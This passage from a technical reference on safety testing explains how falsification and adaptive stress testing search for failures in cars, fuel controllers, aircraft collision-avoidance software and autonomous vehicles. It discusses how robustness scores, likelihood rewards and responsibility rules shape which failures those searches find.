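3. The simulator runs the test, and the program scores the chosen part over only those moments when the other part is already false.
4. If the score is negative, both parts are false at the same moment and the search has found a violation. Otherwise, the result updates the reward for the chosen part.

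For an "and" requirement, breaking either part is enough, so the third step uses every moment.

The reward, which the team calls hill-climbing gain, is the fall from that part's highest score so far to its latest score, divided by the highest score. If the rev score has fallen from 2,000 to 500, the gain is 0.75. Measured in revolutions per hour instead of per minute, the same fall is from 120,000 to 30,000, and the gain is still 0.75. If the speed score has fallen from 70 to 56, its gain is 0.2, so the revs currently look more promising.

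If the search always chose the part with the higher gain, it could get stuck on one that improves quickly at first but never fails. To avoid this, one version of the method occasionally picks a part at random. The other, UCB1, adds a bonus of c√(2 ln(k − 1)/N) to each part's gain, where k is the current round number, N is the number of times the search has chosen that part, and c is a constant. Parts that the search has chosen less often get a larger bonus.

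Because the gain is calculated by division, replacing a unit with a fixed multiple of it doesn't change the gain, and the results in the table above agree with this. On a fuel controller, the UCB1 version also depended much less on scale than Breach did. When the team multiplied the deviation in the controller's air-to-fuel ratio by 1,000, Breach's average fell from 14.4 to 4.8 successes in 30, while the UCB1 version's fell from 16.4 to 15.0. A logarithmic unit such as the decibel could still change the gains, because it would change the ratio of two margins.

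The method also helped without artificial rescaling. The team built 60 requirements from 11 templates, covering the car, the fuel controller and a magnet controller. The UCB1 version had a higher average success rate than Breach on all 11 templates, by 0.6 to 14.1 successes out of 30.

Trying both parts wastes time when the units already lead the search to the right one. For requirements about speed in third gear, with speed multiplied by 0.01, Breach took 57 seconds on average and the UCB1 version took 80. The method also assumes that each part is easy to break separately. If the engine rarely passes 4,000 rpm and the car is rarely slow, the third step often has no moments to score.

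### Longer requirements and ForeSee

The bandit method handles only requirements with two parts, and industrial requirements can be much longer. In *Enhancing Temporal Logic Falsification with Specification Transformation and Valued Booleans*, Lidén Eddeland, Smallbone and colleagues (2019) automatically translated the requirements for two Volvo models into temporal logic. The formulas averaged 61 operators for an electric motor and 34 for a battery.

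ForeSee, one of the tools in the 2025 competition, extends the idea to nested formulas with any number of parts. To compute its score, QB-robustness, ForeSee picks one branch at every "and" or "or" until it reaches a single inequality. It computes a quantitative margin for that inequality and only a Boolean (true-or-false) value for the branches it leaves out. At an "or", a true value in another branch makes the score infinite, since the statement is already satisfied. At an "and", a false value in another branch is already a violation. The sign of the score therefore agrees with the verdict whichever branches ForeSee picks, and the score never compares margins from different inequalities.

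ForeSee chooses the path by Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from programs that play Go. The tree has one leaf for each inequality. The program first tries every branch, then uses UCB1 to choose between them. When it reaches a leaf, it runs CMA-ES briefly, by default for ten generations of tests, using the score for that path. The reward is how far the search has lowered the score, as a fraction of the highest value so far, and the program passes it back up the tree. Promising paths get more simulations, and the search on each path resumes where it last stopped.

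A simple case is the requirement "gear below 6 and speed below 130". The car has only four gears, so the gear condition always holds, but its margin of 2 to 5 hides the speed margin until the speed is almost 130. ForeSee's developers tested a version of this requirement with 30 runs per tool. Breach found a violation in at most two runs, and ForeSee found one in at least 29.

Across 30 requirements for the car, the fuel controller and a floating robot, ForeSee succeeded more often than Breach on 25 and less often on four. The developers also multiplied one signal in each of six requirements by various factors. In two of the six, Breach's success rate fell from nearly 100% to zero as the factor grew, while ForeSee's hardly changed.

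ForeSee still requires choosing the constant c in UCB1, although c is not tied to any physical unit. On a requirement with severe masking, ForeSee did worst with c at zero, which switches off the bonus for rarely tried paths. On an easier requirement, it did worst with c at 1, the highest value tested, because it spent too long exploring.

ForeSee did worse than Breach on four requirements, and one of them shows a more basic limit. To violate that requirement, all of its parts had to fail together, and each was hard to break. No single path was a good guide, so ForeSee wasted the time it spent comparing paths.

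### Adding the margins

Masking can occur even when all quantities have the same unit and range. Akazaki and colleagues describe four waves that each swing between −1 and 1, with the requirement that at least one is below 0.99 at every moment. The requirement is violated only when all four peak together. The score for a moment is 0.99 when three waves are at 1 and the last is at 0, and it is also 0.99 when three are at 0 and the last is at 1, although the waves are then much further from peaking together. Scoring one wave at a time doesn't help much, since the score is infinite unless the other three are already at their peaks.

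Lidén Eddeland and colleagues use a score that differs between these moments. Their valued Booleans pair a true-or-false verdict with a separate number for the margin. Because the verdict is separate, the tester can change how margins combine without changing which runs fail. In the additive version, an "or" with several true parts gets the sum of only the true parts' margins. The moment with three waves at their peaks then scores 0.99, and the moment with one wave at its peak scores 2.97. For an "and" with two true parts, the margins x and y combine to 1/(1/x + 1/y), the formula for electrical resistors in parallel. Both margins affect the result, but the smaller one has more influence.

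A car at 2,000 rpm and a speed of 60 scores 2,040, and slowing to 30 lowers the score to 2,010. The search can now detect the change in speed, but slowing down lowers the score only as much as an extra 30 rpm would. If the engineer measures revolutions per hour instead, the same slowdown lowers the score only as much as an extra 0.5 rpm would. The unit therefore still determines how much the search gains from slowing down compared with revving the engine.

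The additive rule for "if" also multiplies the condition's margin by an arbitrary constant, k (1 in the figures above), to encourage the search to make the condition true first. Switching from minutes to hours and dividing k by 60 gives the same scores, so choosing k is another way of choosing the unit. The team did not test the method with rescaled units.

They compared the additive score with the ordinary one, and with a constant score that is 100 for every pass and −100 for every failure. Each search had 20 runs of up to 1,000 simulations. The table shows how many runs succeeded for five of the requirements.

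| Requirement | Ordinary score | Additive score | Pass or fail only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engine speed limit in fourth gear with the throttle between 45 and 50 (harder of two limits) | 0 | 19 | 0 |
| A set sequence of gears | 4 | 15 | 4 |
| Hold each gear for 1 second after a shift | 12 | 4 | 13 |
| Air-to-fuel ratio within 17 percent of its target | 9 | 7 | 2 |
| Output of a two-input switch never negative | 3 | 3 | 20 |

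The additive score did much better on the first two requirements, where several conditions matter at once, but it did worse than the plain verdict on the gear-holding requirement. The switch is an artificial system the team designed to mislead a search. Its output is negative only when both inputs are above 0.9. Everywhere else, the output falls as the inputs get smaller, so both graded scores lead the search away from the failures.

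Which score works better can depend on the input range, even for the same formula. One formula, a requirement for an electronic signal converter, limits three internal values. With inputs between −0.35 and 0.35, the additive score led to 20 successes and the ordinary score to 12. Widening the range to between −0.45 and 0.45 reversed the counts. Minimising the ordinary score is still common, as Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues note, and results like these make it hard to name a single replacement.

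## Aircraft collision avoidance: miss distance weighed against likelihood

A run that hardly ever happens can have a low robustness score, such as one in which a driver holds the throttle to the floor for 20 seconds. The problem is worse in aviation because other aircraft can force a failure. If a pilot suddenly dives at a nearby aircraft, any warning system may have too little time to prevent a collision, and a search guided only by miss distance could easily settle on that dive.

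Adaptive stress testing instead looks for the most likely sequence of events that ends in a failure. Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2015) introduced it for aircraft collision avoidance software. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) describes the method and its results more fully.

### The aircraft and the simulator

A collision avoidance system is the last protection against a mid-air collision, after flight planning and air traffic control. It tracks nearby aircraft and gives the pilot an advisory, such as "climb at 1,500 feet per minute", about 20 to 40 seconds before a possible collision. TCAS, the system that large aircraft must carry today, follows hand-written rules. Its successor, ACAS X, looks up the best advisory in a table that engineers computed from a probabilistic model of encounters. Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X for the US Federal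 Aviation Administration.

They defined failure as a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally of each other. This definition is itself a proxy for a collision. It lets a simulator treat each aircraft as a point, but Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025), in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, put the chance that such an event is an actual collision below one in ten.

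The simulator runs for up to 50 steps of one second each. At each step it draws disturbances (random events in the environment) from a distribution with known probabilities. In these tests the disturbances were the pilots' changes of speed, climb rate and turn rate, and their probabilities came from a model fitted to radar records of US air traffic. The simulated pilots obeyed every advisory, responding five seconds after the first one and three seconds after any later one.

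### The reward, term by term

Let p(x) be the probability of disturbance x, given the state of the simulation at that moment. The aim is to make the product p(x₁) × p(x₂) × … × p(xₙ) as large as possible, on condition that the run ends in a failure. Reinforcement learning works with a sum of rewards instead of a product with a condition, so the method translates the aim into three terms:

- Each step before the end adds the logarithm of the disturbance's probability. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities.
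- A run that ends in failure loses nothing further. Some versions add a constant bonus.
- A run that ends without a failure incurs a penalty that grows with the miss distance.

Koren and colleagues write the final penalty as α + β × distance, where α is a large constant. Lee and colleagues use only the distance between the aircraft at their closest point.

Two invented paths of three steps show why the penalty must be large.

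| Path | Probability of each step | Sum of logarithms | Total with a penalty of 5 | Total with a penalty of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet flight, no failure | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | −2.1 | −7.1 | −1,002.1 |
| Near mid-air collision | 0.1, 0.01, 0.1 | −9.2 | −9.2 | −9.2 |

With a penalty of 5, the quiet flight has the higher total, so the search selects it and reports no failure. With a penalty of 1,000, any failure of realistic likelihood scores higher than any run without one, and the likelihood term ranks the failures. If the search finds another near mid-air collision in which each of the three steps has a probability of 0.1, the total is −6.9. That is 2.3 higher than −9.2, because the path is ten times as likely and the natural logarithm of 10 is 2.3.

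When the penalty is distance alone, its size depends on the unit, as it did with engine revs and road speed. Two aircraft that avoid a near mid-air collision are at least 100 feet apart, so the penalty in feet is at least 100. In nautical miles it could be as low as 0.016, which is less than the 0.69 penalty for a single fifty-fifty event. Koren and colleagues' constant α avoids this problem because it applies however close the miss was.

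Lee and colleagues consider the closest distance between two aircraft a good guide because it shrinks as their paths converge. But it is an imperfect guide because the failure zone is much wider than it is tall. Two aircraft that pass 450 feet apart horizontally and 105 feet apart vertically are 462 feet from each other, but would fail if their vertical separation were 5 feet smaller. If one passes 150 feet directly above the other, their vertical separation would have to be 50 feet smaller, yet the search scores this pass as closer to failure. This can't produce a false report, because the simulator checks for failure separately, but it can make the search take a less direct route to a failure.

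### Searching through random seeds

Lee and colleagues received ACAS X as a compiled program whose internal state was hidden, so the search couldn't save a promising situation and return to it directly. Instead, they controlled the simulator's random number generator. A generator that starts from the same number, called a seed, always produces the same sequence, so a list of seeds, one per step, fixes a whole encounter. The search can return to any moment by replaying the list up to that moment.

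The searcher is a version of Monte Carlo tree search, the method ForeSee uses to choose between parts of a formula. Each branch of the tree is a seed, and the program adds new seeds from time to time. When a run goes past the known part of the tree, the program finishes the encounter with random seeds. It saves the best complete run so far, because that run often comes from this random part.

Neighbouring seeds produce unrelated behaviour, so the program can't make a turn slightly sharper by changing a seed slightly. It can only learn which openings tend to end badly and try many continuations of those openings.

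### Near mid-air collisions in the prototype

Lee and colleagues searched 100 encounters between two aircraft, running 2,000 simulations for each, and found a near mid-air collision in 18. They sorted these by hand. In several, the aircraft crossed in altitude after a pilot received an advisory but before the pilot reacted, so the pilot began to climb from below the other aircraft. Others involved a fast turn combined with a fast descent, a pilot who first manoeuvred against the advisory, or a level aircraft that suddenly accelerated towards another as they were about to pass. Most had more than one cause.

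Some of these cases are more useful to a designer than others. When aircraft cross during the reaction delay, the timing and direction of the advisory contribute to the failure. After a sudden dive, too little time remains for any advisory to work. ACAS X could intervene earlier as a precaution, but it would then give more unnecessary alerts. Lee and colleagues add that such dives are even rarer than their model predicts, because the real system warns pilots of nearby traffic before it issues an advisory and the simulator leaves those warnings out.

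With three aircraft, the search found near mid-air collisions in 25 of 100 encounters, using 1,000 simulations for each. In some of these encounters, all three aircraft received instructions to follow the same climb rate, so they closed in on each other without gaining vertical separation. The aircraft coordinate in pairs, and each had received conflicting messages from the other two. The developers already knew of this flaw and were working on it.

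The likelihood of a path covers only what happens after the encounter starts. The three-aircraft encounters began with the aircraft evenly spaced on a circle and all heading for its centre, and the reward doesn't account for how rare that is. Even the two-aircraft encounters started from positions the team had chosen as likely to lead to trouble. The 18 and 25 percent therefore measure how often the search succeeded, not how often ACAS X fails.

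Random sampling with the same computing time found no near mid-air collisions in 100 two-aircraft encounters, so the tree search is much better at finding a failure from a given starting position. Random sampling may still find failures when it can also vary the starting position. In a separate evaluation of about six million encounters, a later version of ACAS X had a near mid-air collision probability of 1.7 in 10,000. At that rate, 200,000 random encounters would contain about 35, while the guided search found 18 in 200,000 simulations. This comparison is rough because the set-ups probably differed.

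### Failures that one system has and another avoids

An aviation authority replacing TCAS with ACAS X also needs to know whether ACAS X fails in encounters that TCAS would have resolved. In *Differential Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues search for such cases by running two copies of the simulator on the same seeds, one with each system. The disturbances match until the two systems give different advice.

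The reward adds a bonus R if the system under test fails, and otherwise subtracts its miss distance. For the comparison system, it subtracts R for a failure and otherwise adds the miss distance. It also adds the log-likelihoods from both simulations.

R now has to be large. If it were zero, and leaving the likelihoods aside, a run in which the aircraft miss each other by 300 feet under ACAS X and by 1,500 feet under TCAS would earn 1,200. A run in which ACAS X fails and the aircraft miss by 600 feet under TCAS would earn only 600, although it is the kind of run the tester wants.

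The team searched 2,700 two-aircraft encounters, spending three hours of processor time on each, and kept the ten best paths from every search. Of these 27,000 paths, 28 contained a near mid-air collision with ACAS X that TCAS avoided. The 28 came from ten starting encounters, and the team judged them all rare in operation. In one, two aircraft were each moving vertically toward the other at more than 70 feet per second. ACAS X issued both an advisory to level off, but they crossed in altitude before they could respond. It then strengthened the same advisory, which brought them back toward each other. With TCAS, which issued no advisory, the aircraft passed safely. Lee and colleagues connect this to the deliberate choice to have ACAS X alert later so that it alerts less often.

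With the roles reversed, the search found 39 paths on which TCAS failed and ACAS X did not, from 22 starting encounters. The team was reassured that this agrees with random-sampling studies, which also favour ACAS X. The ten paths from one search may be close variants, so the 22 and 10 starting encounters are probably a better comparison than the 39 and 28 paths. Neither pair measures how much safer ACAS X is. The evaluation of six million encounters estimated that more directly and found a risk about 20 percent lower than with TCAS.

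The team also heavily penalized runs in which a pilot accelerates hard against an advisory, because the developers already knew about these failures and wanted to see others. The penalty keeps these failures from crowding out the rest, but the search no longer looks for the most likely failure overall.

### Flight plans: severity in place of distance

An aircraft's flight management system includes a trajectory predictor, which turns a list of waypoints into a path of straight lines and arcs. In *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020), Moss, Lee and colleagues searched for waypoints and winds that make a predictor under development produce inconsistent output. A run counted as a failure if the predictor's length for an arc differed by more than 10 feet from the length calculated from the arc's radius and angle.

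If D is the largest discrepancy in feet, the miss distance is d = 100 × ln(10/D). A discrepancy of 1 foot gives 230, 10 feet gives zero and 100 feet gives −230. Because d keeps falling past the 10-foot failure threshold, it measures closeness before a failure and severity after one. The reward is ln p − d, where p is the likelihood, and the program multiplies it by 100 if the run fails.

Among failures, the search therefore maximises ln p + 100 × ln(D/10), which is equivalent to maximising p × (D/10)¹⁰⁰. A path with a tenfold larger error scores higher even if it is up to 10¹⁰⁰ times less likely, so severity nearly always determines the ranking, although likelihood still affects the score.

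Multiplying the scores of failures by 100 also steers the search toward severe failures and away from mild ones, which can score lower than passing runs. For example, among three flight plans with ln p = −200, one with a discrepancy of 5 feet passes and scores about −269. One with a discrepancy of 20 feet fails, so its score of −131 becomes about −13,100. One with a discrepancy of 1,000 feet also fails, but scores about +26,000. Moss and colleagues caution that their reward may not suit other problems.

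Each method got 5,000 runs on flights from San Francisco to Los Angeles. Adaptive stress testing found 4,394 failures. Random sampling found 5, and the cross-entropy method, which repeatedly refits its sampling distribution to the best results, found 24. A sample of 5,000 routes from a database of real procedures produced no failures.

Many of the failures came from two identical waypoints in a row, which is possible under the team's distribution but unlikely. Others, which only adaptive stress testing found, had waypoints that were close together but not identical. In one of these, a real fault that random sampling missed, two waypoints lay about 486 feet apart and the predicted arc ran some 3 nautical miles too far. But Moss and colleagues acknowledge that some cases differ only slightly, so the 4,394 failures may come from only a few faults. To learn whether the faults matter in flight,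 engineers would have to run each case through the complete flight management system.

Moss and colleagues also report that the failures they found were about ten times as likely as those found by random sampling. This is hard to check because their formula divides one log-likelihood by another, and when both are negative, a ratio above one would mean the failures were less likely. The size of another entry in the same column suggests that they actually divided the likelihoods.

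### Where the probabilities come from

Adaptive stress testing can separate plausible failures from far-fetched ones only if its disturbance model can tell likely disturbances from unlikely ones. Testers usually build that model from operational data or expert judgement, as *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) notes. Months of radar records show how pilots manoeuvre, but there is little evidence about many other disturbances.

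In *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing*, Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020) tested a neural network that steers a simulated aircraft along a taxiway using camera images. At each step, a verification tool calculated which image change would affect the steering most without altering any pixel by more than a set limit. They assumed that the likelihood of a change depends only on this limit and follows a bell curve centred on zero.

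The search steered the aircraft off the taxiway, more than 10 metres from the centre, by changing pixel values by at most 0.035 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the team instead used the most effective of 5,000 random changes at each step, under the same limit, the aircraft never strayed more than 5 metres from the centre. The effect depends heavily on the pattern of the changes, yet the model gives a calculated pattern the same likelihood as random noise of the same size. The reported likelihoods are therefore a poor guide to how often a real camera would cause this failure. The search did show that the network is easiest to mislead when the aircraft crosses a gap between the dashes of the centre line.

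The same study shows a problem with comparing the likelihoods of paths of different lengths. One failure took 11 steps with changes of 0.040 and had a log-likelihood of −98.1. Another took 26 steps with smaller changes of 0.028 and had a log-likelihood of −125.8, so the shorter path counts as more likely despite its larger changes. But these likelihoods are probability densities, meaning probabilities per unit of disturbance, so their values depend on the unit. The published figures fit a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.01 and disturbances measured in standard deviations. Measuring disturbances on the pixels' own scale instead makes the density at each step 100 times larger, which adds 4.6 to the log-likelihood per step. The totals become −47.5 for the shorter path and −6.1 for the longer one, which reverses the ranking.

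The likelihoods for aircraft encounters have the same weakness. Lee and colleagues report a probability density of 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸ for a near mid-air collision after 36 seconds and 6.5 × 10⁻¹⁷ for one after 48 seconds. Neither number is a probability per encounter, and measuring climb or turn rates in different units could change which is larger.

### One path among many

Koren and colleagues point out that the probability of the most likely failure path is an upper limit for every other failure path. They also warn that this limit doesn't hold if the search stops at a local optimum. Even when the limit holds, it applies only to single paths, not to kinds of failure. Suppose the most likely failure path has a probability of one in a million, and 10,000 paths of a different kind each have a probability of one in ten million. The second kind causes a failure about once in a thousand runs, a thousand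 times as often as the reported path. Testers need other methods to estimate the total probability of failure.

In *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues (2024) measured how much adaptive stress testing misses. For each of several systems, they collected 1,000 failures by random sampling, which took two billion runs for a simulated lunar lander. They then calculated each method's coverage, the share of those failures that were close to at least one failure the method generated. For the lander, 91 percent of the runs that adaptive stress testing generated after training were failures, but they covered only 3 percent of the random sample. The team also tested its own method, which trains a generative model to reproduce the whole range of failures. Of the runs it generated, 67 percent were failures, and they covered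 88 percent of the sample.

On an F-16 autopilot that prevents crashes into the ground, coverage was 0.2 percent for adaptive stress testing and 98 percent for the generative model. The team found no sign of separate kinds of failure in that system, so adaptive stress testing had missed most of the variation within a single kind. Its low coverage is expected, because it was built to return one path. Much of the variety in the ACAS X results probably came from the 100 different starting encounters, since each two-aircraft search returned only its best path.

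## A car at a crosswalk: collisions the car could not avoid

*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2018) applied the method from the aircraft tests to a simulated crosswalk. Many of the collisions the method found were the pedestrian's fault. A pedestrian who walks into a car can leave it no time to avoid the collision, just as a pilot who dives at a nearby aircraft can leave a warning system no time to help.

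### The simulated crosswalk

A car drives at 25 miles per hour along an empty two-lane road towards one or two pedestrians who want to cross. At every step, the search program picks six numbers for each pedestrian. Two set the pedestrian's acceleration, two add errors to the car's measurement of the pedestrian's position, and two add errors to its measurement of the pedestrian's velocity. A filter smooths the measurements before they reach the driving model.

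The driving model is a version of the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula for following another car at a safe distance. It brakes for the nearest pedestrian in the road as it would for a slow car ahead, but ignores anyone who has not yet stepped off the kerb. The team knew this was unsafe and wanted to see whether the search would find such weaknesses.

The score has the same parts as in the aircraft tests. A run without a collision loses 10,000 points, plus 1,000 for every metre between the car and the pedestrian at the end. Each earlier step subtracts log(1 + M), where M is the Mahalanobis distance, a measure of how far the six numbers are from their expected values. For a single number, it is the number of standard deviations from the mean.

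The end penalty depends only on the gap between the car and the pedestrian, regardless of which one closes it. If the car stops 3 metres from the pedestrian, the penalty is 13,000. It falls to 12,000 if the car brakes late and stops a metre closer, or if the car stops in the same place and the pedestrian walks a metre towards it. The search program moves the pedestrian directly, but it can make the car brake late only by corrupting measurements that then pass through a filter, so moving the pedestrian is probably easier. The per-step penalty hardly discourages this, since a disturbance of ten standard deviations adds only 2.4 points.

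The pedestrian model makes a swerve towards the car exactly as likely as a swerve away from it, because the pedestrian's accelerations follow a bell curve centred on zero, wherever the car is. Real pedestrians, though, usually try not to be hit. Koren and colleagues suggest a more realistic model as future work.

### Collisions that were the pedestrian's fault

The team tried three scenarios with different starting positions. In the first, a pedestrian starts 2 metres from the middle of the car's lane, walks into the road and turns towards the car. In the second, the pedestrian starts 4 metres away and walks almost straight ahead, and the car hits them because it ignores them until they are in the road. The third adds another pedestrian on the far side, who walks into the car much as the pedestrian in the first scenario does.

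Koren and colleagues blame the pedestrian in the first and third scenarios, which don't show the designer what to change. They blame the car in the second, and the fix is to make it watch for people beyond the kerb. The search controlled how the pedestrians moved but not where they started, so whether it found this fault depended largely on the starting position the tester chose.

The distance term only guides the search and cannot turn a miss into a collision. The team traces the problem to the target event, which was any collision. A pedestrian walking into the car is a real but unrepresentative failure if the tester is looking for any collision, but a spurious one if the tester is looking for the car's own mistakes, because the collision check then accepts something that isn't the target event.

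*Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Corso, Du and colleagues, 2019) reports the same problem in a busier scene with two cars, one behind the other, and a pedestrian on each side of the road. A run counted as a failure if the front car came within half a metre of a pedestrian or the rear car. In all 25 failures that the search returned with the plain reward, the front car stopped well before the crosswalk, and a pedestrian then came too close to it.

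The team then added a bonus, which they call trajectory dissimilarity, for failures that differ from those already found. The program cuts each path into the same number of segments and finds the average position in each. The dissimilarity of two paths is the average distance between matching positions. The bonus for a new failure is proportional to its average dissimilarity from the best failures so far.

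With the bonus, the search again returned 25 failures. Pedestrians caused 15 of them, the front car caused four by braking too little, and the rear car caused six by following too closely. The bonus exposed two kinds of mistake that the plain reward had missed. But it measures only differences in position, so the search also earns it when a pedestrian reaches a stopped car by an unusual route, and pedestrians still caused most of the failures.

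In *From Conflicts to Collisions*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also argue that searches based on closeness to a collision leave many other hazardous situations unexplored. Their method searches for conflicts, an intermediate kind of hazard, then alters them to produce collisions. On Baidu's Apollo driving software, it found up to 12 types of collision in one run, twice as many as the best earlier methods.

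### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

A more direct remedy is to count only collisions for which the car is responsible, which requires a definition of responsibility. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), working at the driving-technology company Mobileye, proposed one called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. They point out that no car can guarantee it will never be in an accident, since a car boxed in on all sides can't prevent the others from hitting it. They therefore ask only that a car never cause an accident and that it allow for reasonable mistakes by others. RSS turns the legal duty of care into rules about distances and braking that would prevent all accidents if everyone followed them.

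For a car driving behind another road user, the safe distance along the road is

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/2b − w²/2B,

or zero if this comes out negative. Here v is the speed of the car and w the speed of whoever is ahead. The response time is ρ, and a is the most the car may accelerate during that time. Afterwards it must brake by at least b, while B is the hardest that the one ahead can brake. The first three terms add up to the distance the car needs to stop, and the last is the distance the one ahead covers while stopping.

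A similar formula gives the safe sideways distance. A situation is dangerous when both distances are too short, and the proper response depends on which became too short last. The car must brake if it was the distance along the road, but only has to stop moving sideways if it was the sideways distance. A car that keeps to its lane while a pedestrian walks into its side has therefore behaved properly.

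Corso and colleagues used these rules to redefine the target event. A run counts as a failure only if it ends in a collision and the car behaved improperly for more than a set share of the time steps. That share also replaces the distance in the end penalty, so that the search looks for bad driving instead of closeness. (As printed, the formula makes the penalty larger when the car behaves worse, which would have the opposite effect. This is presumably a misprint, since they explain that they expect more improper behaviour to make a collision more likely.)

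They trained a search with each reward on the single-pedestrian scene and drew 1,000 runs from each search. With the plain reward, the car was not at fault in most of the collisions. With the RSS reward, it had behaved improperly in every collision, usually for more than a quarter of the run. In one example, the car doesn't stop for a pedestrian who walks out in front of it because of sensor noise. Under RSS, the car is at fault whether or not a real sensor would produce such noise. The realism of the noise still depends on the disturbance model.

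### The choice of parameters

Corso and colleagues warn that the RSS parameters affect which failures a search finds. They set the response time to zero, because the simulated car reacts without delay, and the minimum braking to 0.7 times the acceleration of gravity. At 25 miles per hour, the safe distance to a pedestrian who isn't moving along the road is then 9.1 metres. Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and Fainekos (2020), in *Search-based Test-Case Generation by Monitoring Responsibility Safety Rules*, used a response time of half a second and gentler minimum braking for highway tests. With those values, the safe distance in the same situation would be 28.7 metres, so a car that is 15 metres from a pedestrian in its path and not braking would be behaving improperly. With Corso and colleagues' values, it would still be behaving properly.

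For highways, Hekmatnejad and colleagues require the car to brake at 4 metres per second squared or more when in danger, but assume that the car ahead never brakes at more than 2.5. With these values, the formula gives a safe distance of zero for two cars travelling at 25 metres per second, so driving bumper to bumper counts as safe. If the car ahead could brake as hard as in the crosswalk tests, the safe distance would be 60 metres. Hekmatnejad and colleagues say that they chose the values for demonstration and that they may not be realistic.

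Measurement alone cannot settle these values. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues leave them to discussions with regulators. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021), which translates RSS into a logic of obligations and permissions, calls the line between assertive and aggressive driving social because it depends on what a particular society accepts.

A better definition of failure doesn't guarantee a better guide for the search either. Hekmatnejad and colleagues wrote the RSS rules in signal temporal logic and compared them with a plain rule against coming too close. They scored each test by its robustness under both definitions.

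| Source of the tests | Number of tests | Broke the closeness rule | Broke the RSS rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 1,000 | 594 (59%) | 229 (23%) |
| Search guided by the closeness rule | 1,000 | 980 (98%) | 594 (59%) |
| Search guided by the RSS rules | 350 | 300 (86%) | 58 (17%) |

In the search guided by the closeness rule, 980 tests broke that rule, and 406 of them broke no RSS rule. This search still produced a far higher share of RSS violations than the search guided by RSS, which did worse than random sampling. Each row comes from a single experiment, and the search guided by RSS was shorter, so the comparison isn't conclusive. The RSS formula has many nested conditions, so its robustness may have the masking and plateaus described earlier for cars, which could explain the poor result. A tester could search with the closeness rule and use RSS only to sort the results.

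### Would a careful driver have avoided it?

Another way to assign blame is to replay the collision with a different driver. Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, do this with models of a "careful and competent driver", the standard in a United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping. They keep the other vehicle's movements as recorded and let a model control the speed of the tested car along its original path. If the model avoids the collision, they count the tested car as at fault.

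They applied this check to their own search, CARS, and to three others. The table shows the percentage of collisions that each model driver avoided.

| Search | UN driver model | Japanese driver model | RSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| STRIVE | 7.3 | 5.8 | 6.1 |
| Bezier-CAT | 21.1 | 36.4 | 15.0 |
| SafeSim | 44.8 | 44.8 | 44.8 |
| CARS | 88.7 | 79.7 | 97.1 |

By this standard, more than nine in ten of the collisions that STRIVE produced don't show that the tested car drove badly. The figure for SafeSim is less certain because it rests on only about 29 collisions. For CARS, the choice of model driver changes the share of collisions counted as avoidable by 17 percentage points, and only 73.8 percent of its collisions are avoided by all three models.

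As written, the training reward for CARS still includes terms for approaching the tested car and a bonus for hitting it, but no term for blame. The high share probably comes more from how the attacking vehicle moves, which a generative model first learns from recorded traffic. When the team replaced that model's output with a simpler one, the share under the UN model fell to 45.2 percent. The attacking vehicle also broke the limits on plausible acceleration in 27 percent of time steps, up from 0.04 percent.

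The model drivers can only brake, so steering might have prevented a collision that they fail to avoid. This may be one reason the share fell to 57.5 percent at roundabouts. All the road users in these tests are vehicles, and Xiao and colleagues say pedestrians would need their own rules. Such rules can differ sharply. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026), a benchmark for driving software, doesn't count a collision as the car's fault if the car was standing still when another vehicle hit it, but it always counts contact with a vulnerable road user as the car's fault. Read literally, this means a stopped car is at fault when a pedestrian runs into it, while under RSS it would not be.

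Simpler tests of avoidability can mislead in other ways. *Teach-to-Crash* (Ghazal, Gaaloul and Maxim, 2026) counts a collision as avoidable if, at any sampled moment in the last two seconds, the tested car had at least 5 metres of space to the side or enough clear road ahead to stop. A collision in which the car is struck from behind on an open road therefore counts as avoidable, although the car may have done nothing wrong. The paper calls its thresholds heuristic and the result weak evidence of a correctable fault.

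Even so, their comparison shows that a search guided by closeness alone can produce many collisions that the car could not avoid. PAFOT, one of the methods they tested, evolves scenarios towards short distances and short times to collision. It produced the most collisions per simulated hour, 179 against 136 for the team's own method, which uses two language models. But only about 31 percent of PAFOT's collisions were avoidable by this test. The team suggests that, in some runs, PAFOT learned to place another car right beside the tested car, which caused a burst of almost immediate collisions. With the team's own method, 40 percent of collisions were avoidable in one set-up and 80 percent in another, where the tested car chose its speed differently, so the percentage depends heavily on the set-up as well as on the search.

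### One large jolt or four small ones

The crosswalk score also distorts likelihood, regardless of who is at fault in the collision. Koren and colleagues, in their general description of adaptive stress testing, recommend a penalty at each step proportional to the logarithm of the disturbance's probability, as in the aircraft tests. Their crosswalk example instead uses the Mahalanobis distance M, as do Corso and colleagues and *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (2019). The original crosswalk study uses log(1 + M).

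Neither penalty is proportional to the log-likelihood. For disturbances that follow a bell curve, the log-likelihood of a step is a constant minus M²/2, while the penalty rises only in proportion to M or more slowly. The figures below were calculated from the formulas for this reference, not taken from the papers. They compare runs that have the same number of steps and are undisturbed except at the steps being compared.

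| Disturbances in the run | Fall in log-likelihood | Cost with M | Cost with log(1 + M) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of M = 4 | 8 | 4 | 1.6 |
| Four of M = 2 | 8 | 8 | 4.4 |
| Four of M = 1 | 2 | 4 | 2.8 |
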